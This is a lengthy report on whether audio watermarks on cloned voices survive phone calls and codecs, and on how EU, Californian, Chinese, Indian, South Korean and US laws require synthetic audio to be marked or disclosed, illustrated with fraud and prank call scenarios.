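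CRAW's weakest score was 0.826, which means its detector found about 71% of the marked clips. AWARE, the best rival on neural codecs, scored 0.252 on EnCodec, finding about 15%. CRAW had an advantage because Chernin and Fetaya trained it against a neural codec and used the rivals as released. Their results show that a watermark can survive at least some neural codecs, but they did not try the Descript codec, the hardest known test, which defeated every method in RAW-Bench, including the retrained ones.

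AudioSeal kept 65% of its messages after EnCodec in RAW-Bench and almost none in Chernin and Fetaya's table, probably because RAW-Bench compressed the audio less, using EnCodec at two to four times the bitrate. Repeated compression can also remove the mark. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), after four passes through EnCodec at a fairly generous 24 kilobits a second, the detector found AudioSeal's mark in 11.2% of clips and the mark of the paper's own method, DeltaMark, in 89.3%.

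But DeltaMark's complete message survived only 24.6% of the time. With the newer methods, a detector can often still find a mark after it can no longer read the message in it. Detecting the mark is enough to warn a listener, but the police would need the message to find out which company's customer made the clip.

The broadest review, *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), rebuilt nine watermarking schemes and tested them on more than 200,000 marked clips, using 22 types of distortion in 109 settings. Its results are also the bleakest, since no scheme withstood every setting. That standard is very demanding, because a scheme falls short if it fails in a single setting, and most of the settings have little to do with phone calls. Wen and colleagues also point out that nobody can repair a mark in a clip that is already in circulation. All these results overstate how well marks would survive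 criminals, because a person who sets out to remove a watermark can often do so.

### A marked clone on the phone

Suppose a criminal uses a tool that marks its output to make a clip in a daughter's voice, then plays it to her mother over the phone. The mark faces several obstacles on the way, and researchers have studied some much better than others.

Cloned speech may go straight from the computer into the call, or it may come out of a loudspeaker into a phone's microphone. In the second case, the room adds echo and the equipment alters the sound. According to Wen and colleagues, the designers of the nine schemes did not claim that their marks survive playback and re-recording. RAW-Bench did test echo, and at the harsh setting complete messages survived 22% of the time with AudioSeal, 45% with SilentCipher, 57% with Timbre and 73% with WavMark. Retraining raised SilentCipher to 95%, so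 echo alone looks solvable.

The phone or calling app may also filter out background noise, which could damage a watermark more than the phone line does. When Chernin and Fetaya added noise as loud as the speech and then removed it with software, AudioSeal's score fell to 0.03, while CRAW's stayed at 0.94. That much noise is extreme, and a filter presumably does less damage in a quiet room, where it has less to remove.

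Traditional phone lines carry only a narrow band of sound, up to about 3.4 kHz, which engineers store as 8,000 samples a second. The table above suggests that watermarks can survive this, though people often assume they can't. All five methods scored above 0.99 after resampling to 8 kHz, and AudioSeal's mark survived even the loss of everything above 2 kHz. Latent-Mark does well against neural codecs but was less robust here. A filter that removed everything above 4 kHz cut its detection rate on audiobook speech to 76%, while AudioSeal's stayed at 100%.

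The narrow band is a bigger problem for live clones. A tool that produces speech during a conversation can't wait for the end of a clip before marking it, so it needs a watermark that works on a stream. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested the ordinary and streaming versions of AudioSeal. After a round trip through 8 kHz, the ordinary version's bit accuracy was 99.9%, while the streaming version's was no better than chance. CRAW's problem with live speech is its speed. It takes about 171 milliseconds on a graphics chip to mark a clip, longer than SynthVC's 77-millisecond delay for converting a voice, and CRAW's developers have so far timed it only on complete clips.

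Developers can design a mark for the narrow frequency band of telephone audio. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that the frequencies its usual mark occupies hold only 4.5% of the energy of an 8 kHz phone recording. A second version uses the range from 345 to 3,618 Hz, which holds 94.4%. The detector verified this version in all 72 phone recordings tested, even after compression and other changes. But the researchers added the mark to recordings of calls that had already taken place, so the experiment does not show whether it would survive transmission over a telephone network.

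Whether a mark survives a call also depends heavily on the speech codec. The most relevant figures come from *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that marks genuine callers' voices rather than cloned ones, using inaudible sound that the phone bounces off the speaker's moving mouth. In tests with several codecs used for phone and internet calls, the detector found 98% of the marks with G.711, the standard landline codec, the same as with no codec. With Opus it found 97% at 96 kilobits a second but only 8% at 48 kilobits, and with Speex at 16 kilobits it found 6%.

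False positives make these figures worse. In the same test, the detector reported a mark in 19% of unmarked clips without a codec. With Opus at 48 kilobits, that rose to half, so the detector was more likely to flag unmarked speech than marked speech. This is only one watermark design, and one with a different purpose might do better. But the pattern agrees with Juvela and Wang's results, in which an unprepared detector performed close to chance after Opus at 16 kilobits.

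Mobile calls also use low bitrates, typically about 12 to 24 kilobits a second, and their own codecs, AMR and EVS. None of the benchmarks described above included either codec. CRAW, and to a lesser extent AudioSeal, survived MP3 compression at 8 kilobits a second, which is a similarly low bitrate. But music codecs discard different information from speech codecs, so those results are not a reliable guide to whether the marks would survive a mobile call.

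The network also loses some pieces of speech, and the receiving phone fills the gaps with a guess at the missing sound. In the closest published test, Chernin and Fetaya cut 95% out of the middle of each clip, and AudioSeal and CRAW both still scored above 0.99 on what was left. This suggests that marks running through the whole recording should survive short gaps, although many tiny gaps filled with invented sound differ from one long cut.

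Tests that combine all these stages are rare. *CallShield* (2026) describes a 16-bit watermark for authenticating callers over live audio channels. At its lowest strength, the watermark kept more than 91% of its bits in several simulated phone distortions and 92% in clean audio. If errors are independent, a 92% recovery rate gives a perfect message only about 26% of the time, and a message with at most one error about 63% of the time. Hao and colleagues ran a live trial with five people over eight days, and the detector found the mark in every session, but the phones were connected over the internet. There seems to be no published test of a marked clone over an ordinary mobile call.

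It is therefore partly true that marks are lost before they reach the listener. Signed metadata certainly is. Good watermarks probably survive a landline call but may well be lost on calls with low bitrates or strong noise filtering, and nobody has shown what happens to them on a mobile network. Engineers at a phone company could find out in a few weeks by playing marked clips over their own network.

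### Two layers in the European code

European law requires providers to mark synthetic audio, and a code by Bontcheva and colleagues sets out how companies can do so. They consider no single technique good enough at present, so companies that sign the code add both digitally signed metadata and an inaudible watermark. Companies may also keep logs, or fingerprints that help them recognise their own output later, but these don't replace either mark. A company may use a single mark if it can prove that this works at least as well, or if its system is part of a closed product that prevents the output from leaving.

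Using both metadata and a watermark makes sense for files, because the watermark can survive re-encoding that destroys the metadata. A phone call doesn't carry the metadata, so the watermark has no backup.

The code's list of processing that marks should survive closely resembles what happens to speech in a phone call. It includes noise, filtering, repeated compression, voice enhancement, cropping, changes of pitch and speed, and playback followed by re-recording. Companies also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal and copying onto other content, which could make a genuine recording look synthetic. The list is ambitious, given the finding that none of nine watermark designs was even claimed to survive re-recording.

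Companies have to meet the code's requirement only "to the extent technically feasible", and the code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may test against their own. A company could meet the code with a watermark that works on podcasts but fails on every phone call, if it could argue that nothing better was feasible. The results for CRAW make that argument harder to defend than it was a year ago, at least for finished recordings.

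Under the code, companies must make their detectors free, and open them to the general public if the public may come across the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users in some cases. Since one company's detector normally can't read another's watermark, companies must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this with a standard way of passing a clip to the right detector, a publicly readable label in the content that names the detector, a shared detector, or something equivalent.

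On a call, an audio signal that points to a watermark faces the same obstacles as the watermark itself. A shared detector would be more useful, particularly in a phone or calling app, where it could check a voice without a frightened listener having to do anything. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to work towards detectors inside communication platforms, but do not require it.

### When a detector finds no mark

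Listeners currently have no official list of voice tools that mark their output. Bontcheva and colleagues mention public registries only as something that others may create. The C2PA list shows which watermarking methods exist, but not which cloning services use them. The benchmarks don't help either, because Özer, Chernin and their colleagues marked the recordings themselves instead of testing the output of commercial services.

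The licences for AudioSeal, WavMark and another speech-marking library called Perth all allow commercial use, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. Perth can detect only whether a mark is present. According to its documentation, the mark survives compression and resampling, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evaluation of Perth.

A detector can find no mark for at least four reasons. The voice may be human, the tool may not have added a mark, the mark may have been too damaged to read, or the listener may have used the wrong company's detector. Only the first is reassuring, and the result doesn't show which applies.

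Finding no mark is weak evidence that a voice is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a voicemail is equally likely to be real or cloned, that 40% of clones come from tools that add marks, that half of those marks survive, and that she has the right detector. She would find a mark on one clone in five. If she finds none, the probability that the voice is cloned falls only from 50% to 44%.

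Even that overstates the value of a clean result in a fraud case, because criminals can choose tools that don't add marks. If only one in ten of their clones came from a tool that adds them, a clean result would lower the probability of cloning from 50% to 49%.

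## Do disclosure laws cover synthetic audio?

Whether a cloning tool marks its output depends largely on whether a law requires it to. The broad disclosure laws in the European Union, California, China, India and South Korea all cover audio. When these laws leave out a medium or treat it more leniently, it is usually text. Some narrower American laws on sexual images, elections and advertising were written with fake pictures in mind and do leave out sound.

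### The European Union

Two duties in Article 50 of the AI Act apply to recorded speech. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text with the amendments of July 2026, requires providers of systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output so that software can detect it. This is Article 50(2). Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deep fakes, which can be images, audio or video. (A third duty, to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, matters mostly for phone calls.)

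In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission defines audio as any sound signal that people can hear, including speech and music. If a video has a soundtrack, the provider has to mark both the pictures and the sound. The Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need a mark. Noise removal and small changes in playback speed count as standard editing and do not need one.

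Voice conversion probably does not qualify for the Act's exemption for systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Although conversion keeps the words, the Commission also considers changes to style and intent, and its example of speech in a specific person's voice does not depend on how the speech was produced.

One exemption covers customised synthetic voices used by people who have lost their speech. The Commission says that this output needs no mark because the software does not change what the person means. This is another reason why an unmarked voice may still be synthetic.

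The European Commission breaks the definition of a deep fake in Article 3(60) of the EU AI Act into four tests. The content must closely resemble something, that thing must be "existing", it must be a person, object, place, entity or event, and the content must be able to mislead someone about its authenticity or truth. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper podcast with cloned voices of its regular presenters and a guest discussing the news.

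A clip can be a deep fake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission also rejects the "average person" as the standard for judging deep fakes. If a company can foresee that children or elderly people will hear a clip, the clip may count as a deep fake if it would mislead them. Cloned voices for fictional characters in audiobooks, games and animation are not deep fakes if nobody is deceived about who is narrating.

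Generic synthetic voices are a less clear case, because they imitate nobody in particular and so do not resemble an "existing" person in the ordinary sense. The Commission interprets "existing" more broadly, to include people who could plausibly exist, and counts realistic AI personas as persons. On that reading, a generic newsreader voice that listeners take for a human could be a deep fake too. The broad reading fits the Act's purpose, since an invented person can deceive people as well as a copied one, but it means "existing" excludes little beyond fantastical beings such as dragons. Clones of real people qualify on either reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether generic voices also qualify.

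The Act is stricter about voices than about writing. Its definition of a deep fake never covers text, as a table in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. Deployers have to label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. If a newspaper publishes an AI-written summary of a council meeting that an editor has checked, the text needs no label. An audio version in a presenter's cloned voice does need one, because the exception for editorial review applies only to text.

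A deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark to meet its own duty. According to the Commission, people must be able to notice the disclosure without tools, so a watermark does not count as a label.

### Who has to comply, and since when

Someone who makes a voice clone purely for personal reasons falls outside the definitions of provider and deployer, so they have no duty to label it, even when they post it on social media. The provider of the tool must still mark the output.

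Article 50 has no general exemption for open-source software, but the Act distinguishes complete AI systems from components such as models. A company that releases only a speech model for others to build on has no duty to mark its output, though the Commission encourages it to add marks. The duty falls on whoever builds an application around the model and offers it under their own name. A person who downloads the model and runs it at home may therefore never use software that was required to mark its output. This gap exists for every medium, but it is especially easy to exploit for voice cloning because current speech models can run on ordinary computers.

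Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the extension does not apply to labels. Established cloning services could therefore lawfully produce unmarked audio for four more months. Nobody has to retroactively mark or label clones made before August.

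Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

The Commission judged the code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that follow an adequate code have a recognised way to show that they comply, though Orrick adds that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

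By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling, so 56 signed both. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic all signed the part on marking. Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning software and developed the Perth watermark, signed both parts.

Companies that have not signed the code have the same legal duties, but they must show in another way that they meet them. The Commission suggests they compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns them to expect more requests for information.

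### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act, known as SB 942, in 2024. Its main requirements took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote them within two months.

The original text of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, published on Public.Law, required large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated image, video and audio content. The definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but TechInformed notes that the duties do not extend to text. Someone who looked only at California would conclude that disclosure laws do not cover text.

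The hidden disclosure had to include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. This information fits easily in metadata, but not in a typical speech watermark. AudioSeal's 16-bit message has only 65,536 possible values, so a service that made more clips than that could not give each one its own identifier. A 32-bit message has about 4.3 billion possible values, but it is harder to recover from damaged audio. The law required the disclosure only where technically feasible and reasonable, so a provider could argue that the full record belongs in the metadata, which a phone call does not carry.

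California's SB 1000 replaced parts of the Act. It became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the threshold of one million monthly users. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use. This matters for voice cloning because a small service can do as much harm to a family as a large service can.

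*SB 1000* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses the June version of the bill, which kept the hidden mark but removed the duty to offer users a label that people can see or hear. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both laws, argued that visible labels imply that anything without a label is authentic, a problem known as the implied truth effect. He also conceded that some marking methods do not yet withstand compression or added noise.

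California's Act binds the makers of the tools. Unlike Article 50(4), it does not require a company that uses a cloned voice in a podcast or an advertisement to tell anyone. A separate state law, AB 2355, requires political committees to disclose AI-altered advertisements, including audio. For other audio, a California listener has to have the clip, guess which provider's tool made it, and check it with that provider's verification tool.

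Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must also check the content they carry for provenance data that follows established standards. They would not have to look for a speech watermark that follows no such standard. Makers of recording devices, which the law defines to include voice recorders, have duties from 2028. Those duties would help people prove that a genuine recording is genuine.

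### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require an audible or visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The duty to label speech comes from an earlier regulation on synthetic media, which expressly lists services that generate human voices or imitate particular ones.

The Chinese measures also bind more people than the European ones. The service that generates the audio must label it, the platform that distributes it must check the metadata, and the person who posts it must declare that it is synthetic. Users can ask the service for a copy without the audible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Film studios have good reasons to want such copies, but fraudsters would want them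 too, although the record would help the police trace whoever made the request.

India added rules on "synthetically generated information" to its regulations for online services in February 2026. The term covers audio, visual and audiovisual content that looks or sounds real and portrays a person or event in a way that people are likely to take for genuine. Services that let people make such content must label it and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata or a similar record of origin. For audio, the label must be a spoken disclosure at the start. A draft from October 2025 would have allowed the disclosure anywhere in the first 10% of the recording, or up to four minutes into a 40-minute podcast.

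Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers by technical means, and label the synthetic ones. The rules therefore cover a voice clone made with foreign or home-made software if someone uploads it to one of these platforms.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers synthetic audio. Companies must indicate that generative AI produced their output. If the output is sound, images or video that people would find hard to distinguish from reality, users must be able to recognise the notice clearly. For works of art, the notice can take a form that does not interfere with the work.

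These duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A broadcaster that uses someone else's tool to clone a presenter's voice is a user under the Act, so it has no duty to tell its listeners. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

| Law | Media | Whom it binds | Label or mark |
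|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Audio, image, video, text | Providers | Mark |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deep fakes in image, audio or video; some published text | Deployers | Label |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Image, video, audio | Makers of generative AI systems open to the public in California | Mark |
| China, labelling measures | Text, image, audio, video, virtual scenes | AI services, platforms and people who post | Both |
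| India, 2026 rules | Audio, visual, audiovisual | Services that let people make synthetic content; large social media platforms | Both |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Generative AI output, with a stricter rule for realistic sound, images and video | Companies that develop AI or offer AI products | Label for realistic content; a mark can be enough for other output |

The rules in all six rows of the table cover audio, but they differ considerably in whom they bind, which determines whether a listener is told that a voice is synthetic. Only the EU, China and India require somebody to label a realistic clone that a professional user made with another company's tool and posted online.

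### Laws that leave sound out

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies only to an "intimate visual depiction", so it does not cover an audio-only sexual recording fabricated in someone's cloned voice. This is a real gap for victims, but it is a poor example of disclosure law overlooking sound, because the Act does not require anyone to label synthetic media.

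Several state laws cover images or video but not audio alone. Virginia's law against distributing fabricated nude images covers a "videographic or still image". Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deceptive "deep fake video" within 30 days of an election. The robocall that imitated President Biden's voice contained no video, so making the same call to Texas voters would not have broken that law.

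An audio-only fake can matter in an election. The California committee describes a recording that spread in Slovakia days before the 2023 vote, in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the election. He lost, but that does not show that the recording caused his defeat. Because the fake was only audio, its maker did not need to match a face or a setting.

Other states did include sound. Minnesota's definition of a deep fake lists sound recordings, and Washington requires a disclosure on synthetic images, audio and video in election advertising. In longer audio, Washington's law requires a spoken disclosure at least every two minutes, while the European code sets no maximum interval.

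There seems to be no reliable count of the state laws that omit sound. Most states now have some law on sexual or political deepfakes, and a count would depend on how courts interpret words such as "depiction". The examples suggest that sound is missing most often from early election laws and from laws on sexual images, which legislators wrote in response to fake nude pictures. Both kinds of law are mostly prohibitions rather than disclosure requirements.

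New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement contains an AI-generated performer. It exempts audio advertisements, so a radio commercial with an invented voice needs no notice. The law also covers only performers whom nobody would recognise as a particular real person, so it would not require a notice for a cloned voice even on television.

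### Rights over a voice

Some laws that people cite in discussions of voice cloning are meant to give people control over the use of their own voice, not to require disclosure.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice from unauthorised commercial use, including simulations that people can readily identify as that person. It also allows lawsuits against companies that distribute software whose main purpose is to copy people's voices without permission. The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar federal right over realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance.

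A voice right belongs to the speaker, who can give permission, charge for it or sue, but it doesn't require anyone to tell listeners that a voice is cloned. The company in the section on labels sends customers a message in a clone of its founder's voice. Because she agreed, the message doesn't violate her rights under the Tennessee law, and the company doesn't have to mention AI. In the EU, the same message would probably count as a deep fake, which the company would have to label.

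A cloned voice can be clearly disclosed and still violate the rights of the person it copies. If a record producer releases a song in a famous singer's cloned voice without permission, the singer can sue even if the producer clearly announces that the voice is synthetic. The first draft of NO FAKES, from 2023, expressly ruled out a disclaimer as a defence. The European Commission likewise reminds deployers that labelling a deep fake does not excuse them from laws that protect people's voices. Generic synthetic voices copy no particular person, so nobody holds a right in them that could lead to any kind of notice.

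Voice rights may still reduce the number of forged clones. Some cloning services only ask users to tick a box confirming consent, but a company that could be liable for its customers' clones has a reason to ask for proof. Asking for proof can prevent a forged clone from being made, but a lawsuit over an existing one comes long after people have heard it.

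## Do disclosure laws reach a private phone call?

In the European Union, a company that publishes a cloned voice has to label it, and the maker of the cloning tool has to mark it. The law therefore covers audio, but with gaps that depend on the channel and the speaker. A private phone call is a good test of those gaps because there is no platform between the two people to add a label, and the caller may be a private individual or a criminal.

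A third duty in the AI Act could apply to a call. Article 50(1) requires providers of systems that hold conversations to design them so that people learn they are talking to AI. The European Commission explains in its guidelines who and what these duties exclude, and several of the exclusions matter a great deal for phone calls.

### What the European rules leave out

Purely personal deep fakes need no label, even on social media. Under point 19 of the guidelines, a person loses this exemption if they regularly earn money from the activity or act in the course of a business. The Commission seems to have loosened this rule during drafting. The May draft refused the exemption to a person who publicly posted a deep fake of a mayor, according to the blog ravinote (2026).

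Point 16 gives hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters as examples of businesses that only pass on what others have made. It doesn't mention phone companies, but they presumably count too, since they have no say in how the speech they carry is made.

Point 24 exempts open-source components such as bare speech models. But someone who builds a working voice cloner from them may become a provider, because the Commission counts organisations that develop a system for their own use as providers. A thief who became a provider this way would have to mark his output, which he is unlikely to do.

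Point 88 covers live content that people consume immediately and nobody records. Providers may leave it unmarked only if marking is technically infeasible and the people exposed to it know that AI generated it. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, where the person using the software also sees and hears the result and can therefore be informed by a notice in the software. On a phone call, the software runs on the caller's computer, so the listener would not see a notice displayed there.

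A company selling live voice conversion for phone calls therefore seems unable to rely on point 88 unless the listener also hears a notice. The Commission does not say this, and the company could cite the general rule that providers need not use technology that is unavailable or would not work in their system. However, AudioSeal already has a streaming version, so the company could hardly argue that live speech cannot be marked and would have to argue instead that the mark does not survive the call.

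Even a mark that survives may never inform anyone. The Act requires people to get the information by their first exposure to the content. For marks, point 77 defines first exposure as the moment a person opens a detector to check where the content came from. Suppose a mother hears her daughter's cloned voice, believes it and wires the money. By that definition, her first exposure has not happened yet, and the provider has done nothing wrong. The definition is reasonable for a signal that people cannot perceive without software, but it means marks help only people who are already suspicious.

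### Five cases

A newspaper produces a podcast with a clone of its regular host's voice, which the Commission counts as a deep fake. The newspaper is the deployer, not the employees who operate the software. It has to announce the clone aloud at the start, and again later if people are likely to begin listening partway through. The provider of the cloning tool has to mark the audio, but the podcast platform has no duty under Article 50. The law works as intended in this case, which does not involve a phone call.

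If a political party in an EU country sends voters a recorded call in a clone of its candidate's voice, the party is the deployer, and the clone is a deep fake even if the candidate approved every word. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include a video of a chief executive's realistic avatar congratulating the staff. Voters should therefore hear a label as the call begins. Article 50(1) does not apply, because a recording cannot respond to anyone. A party that operates from outside the Union has the same duty, because it deliberately directs the calls at people inside it.

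The guidelines also define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use AI and for how it is used, even if a freelancer runs the software for them. If European law had applied to the Biden robocall, the deployer would have had to label it. Steven Kramer, who commissioned the audio, fits the definition better than Paul Carpenter, who made it. Voters would have had a right to the label, but Kramer had a strong incentive to leave it out.

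If a company sets up an AI agent that phones employees in a clone of their manager's voice to arrange shifts, all three duties apply. The agent's provider has to build in a notice, and for phone calls the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone is not enough on its own, and neither is the word "assistant", which could describe a human. Under point 31 the agent also has to say whom it is acting for. If an employee asks whether she is talking to a machine, the agent has to tell her.

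The Act waives the notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this to cases that leave almost no doubt. It treats a human-sounding voice as a reason for doubt, so the exemption doesn't cover a good clone. The company, as deployer, must also label the clone. One sentence could probably meet both duties, for example "This is an AI system calling for Anna Novak, in a copy of her voice."

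The notice for conversational systems depends less on the caller's honesty than any other duty in Article 50, because the provider builds it into the product. The Commission says people must get the notice whoever the deployer is. If a fraudster rents the same agent to pose as the manager, the agent should still give the notice. To avoid this, he would have to disable the notice or find an agent without one.

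If a human fraudster calls a mother and uses live voice conversion to sound like her daughter, the notice probably does not apply. The mother is talking to a person who uses a tool, and the Commission excludes conversations in which a person, rather than the system itself, delivers the AI's output.

The guidelines do not discuss criminals as deployers, so whether the fraudster has to label the voice must be inferred. Point 19 treats an activity as professional if a person gains "an economic benefit on a regular basis" from it, as someone who defrauds families every week does. He decides how to use the software, and his clone resembles an existing person and is meant to appear authentic. He is therefore a deployer, and he breaks the law on every call by not announcing the clone. The argument is weaker for someone who does it once, because he has no regular income from it. But the exemption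 covers only purely personal use, and extorting money from a stranger is hard to describe that way.

The provider of the conversion software has to mark the speech, though it is disputed whether this duty covers live content. The phone company has no duty to disclose anything. The mother hears her daughter's voice with no notice that it is cloned.

Finally, a man clones his brother's voice and phones their mother as a prank. This is purely personal use, so he has no duty to label the call. The provider must still mark the audio, as in the Commission's example of deep fakes on a family Christmas card. The mother hears no label, so she relies on her son to tell her the voice was cloned. If he makes a living from prank videos, his use is professional and he becomes a deployer. This is also an inference, but it follows fairly directly from point 19.

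| Case | Who has to tell the listener | Who has to mark the audio | What the listener hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast with a cloned host | The publisher | Provider of the cloning tool | A disclaimer at the start |
| Campaign robocall | The campaign | Provider of the cloning tool | A disclaimer, if the campaign obeys the law |
| AI agent in a manager's voice | The agent's provider and the company using the clone | The agent's provider, unless point 88 applies | A notice at the start and when she asks |
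| Fraudster using live voice conversion | The fraudster (inference) | Provider of the conversion software | Only the cloned voice |
| Family prank | Nobody | Provider of the cloning tool | Only the cloned voice |

### Speaker, channel and medium

Most of the gap in the fraud case comes from who makes the call. If a bank, rather than a fraudster, made the call in a clone of a branch manager's voice, it would have a duty to label the clone, and it would probably comply because it has a licence and a reputation to lose.

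The medium matters much less. If the fraudster sends the mother a fake photograph of her daughter in a private message, he breaks the same duty and she sees no label. For private messages, the law is weaker on text than on voice. If he writes to her in her daughter's style, Article 50(4) does not apply, because it covers only text published to inform the public.

The channel also matters, though less than the speaker. If someone posts a clone on a very large online platform, the platform has duties of its own. The EU's Digital Services Act requires it to assess and reduce the risks it creates for society, and lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the possible measures. The AI Act places no comparable duty on phone companies. The narrower form of the claim is therefore largely right about European law.

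### American telephone law

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 regulates the phone call itself by restricting robocalls. The FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) defines robocalls to include any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice, so a single call can qualify. On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act.

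The ruling did not create a duty to disclose that a voice is synthetic. According to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*, callers need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and some exempted cases, and the message must identify whoever is responsible for the call. When the voice is a clone, knowing who is responsible may be more useful than knowing that the voice is synthetic. People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

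The FCC's reasoning fits text-to-speech better than voice conversion. The agency called such messages artificial "because a person is not speaking them". When a fraudster uses live voice conversion, a person is speaking, and the software only changes how he sounds. A court could still find that the voice the victim hears is artificial, but the ruling's explanation supports the opposite conclusion. The brother in the family prank might be making an illegal robocall if he used text-to-speech to phone his mother's mobile. He could argue that she consented to his calls when she gave him her number.

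The penalties for the Biden robocall depended little on the cloned voice. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids faking a caller's number to defraud or harm people. A human impressionist calling from the same faked number would have broken the same law. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

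In September 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated calls. Callers would also have had to disclose their use of AI when asking for consent, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts*. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to communicate by phone would have been exempt. The law firm Perkins Coie quotes a proposed definition that includes any tool used "to artificially generate a voice", which might also have covered voice conversion.

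The FCC has not adopted the proposal. Its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), from August, lists the proposal among long-term actions. The last recorded step is the end of the comment period in October 2024, and the next is "undetermined". The agency's draft order of September 2026 deals mainly with how people withdraw consent to robocalls, and its summary includes no duty to disclose AI.

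Congress could impose a disclosure duty instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a bill, the Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act, that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027.

The FTC instead uses a rule against impersonation. Since April 2024 the rule has prohibited people from falsely posing as a government body or a business, by any method, and it allows the agency to seek civil penalties and recover victims' money in federal court. The voicemail in the voice of a Florida sheriff's captain would break this rule, and so would a call from a fake chief executive. The call in the voice of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter would not, because it impersonated an individual. In February 2024 the FTC proposed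 extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for impersonation. The agency does not seem to have finalized the extension.

States are filling part of this gap. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 article from Wiley, reports that they are increasingly imposing civil and criminal liability for AI-generated content that copies a person's identity or voice. Like the FTC's rule, these laws punish the imitation but give the person who answers the phone no information during the call.

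### Lithuania's proposals

Lithuania's members of parliament have also turned to bans and consent rules. In September 2026 Birutė Vėsaitė, a Social Democrat, proposed a ban on distributing AI-generated content that creates a false impression of real people, their statements or their actions. The ban would apply where the content could unlawfully influence democratic processes, threaten national security or significantly violate people's rights (Daily Baltic, *Lithuanian MP proposes ban on deceptive AI-generated content*, 2026). Parliament has begun to consider the proposal (Diena.lt, *Seimas svarsto riboti dirbtinio intelekto turinį*, 2026).

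A fraud call in a daughter's voice would match much of that description. But according to Lrytas' *B. Vėsaitė siūlo naują draudimą kovai su dezinformacija* (2026), Vėsaitė would put the ban in the Law on the Provision of Information, whose Lithuanian name refers to informing the public. A call to one person probably does not count as distributing information to the public.

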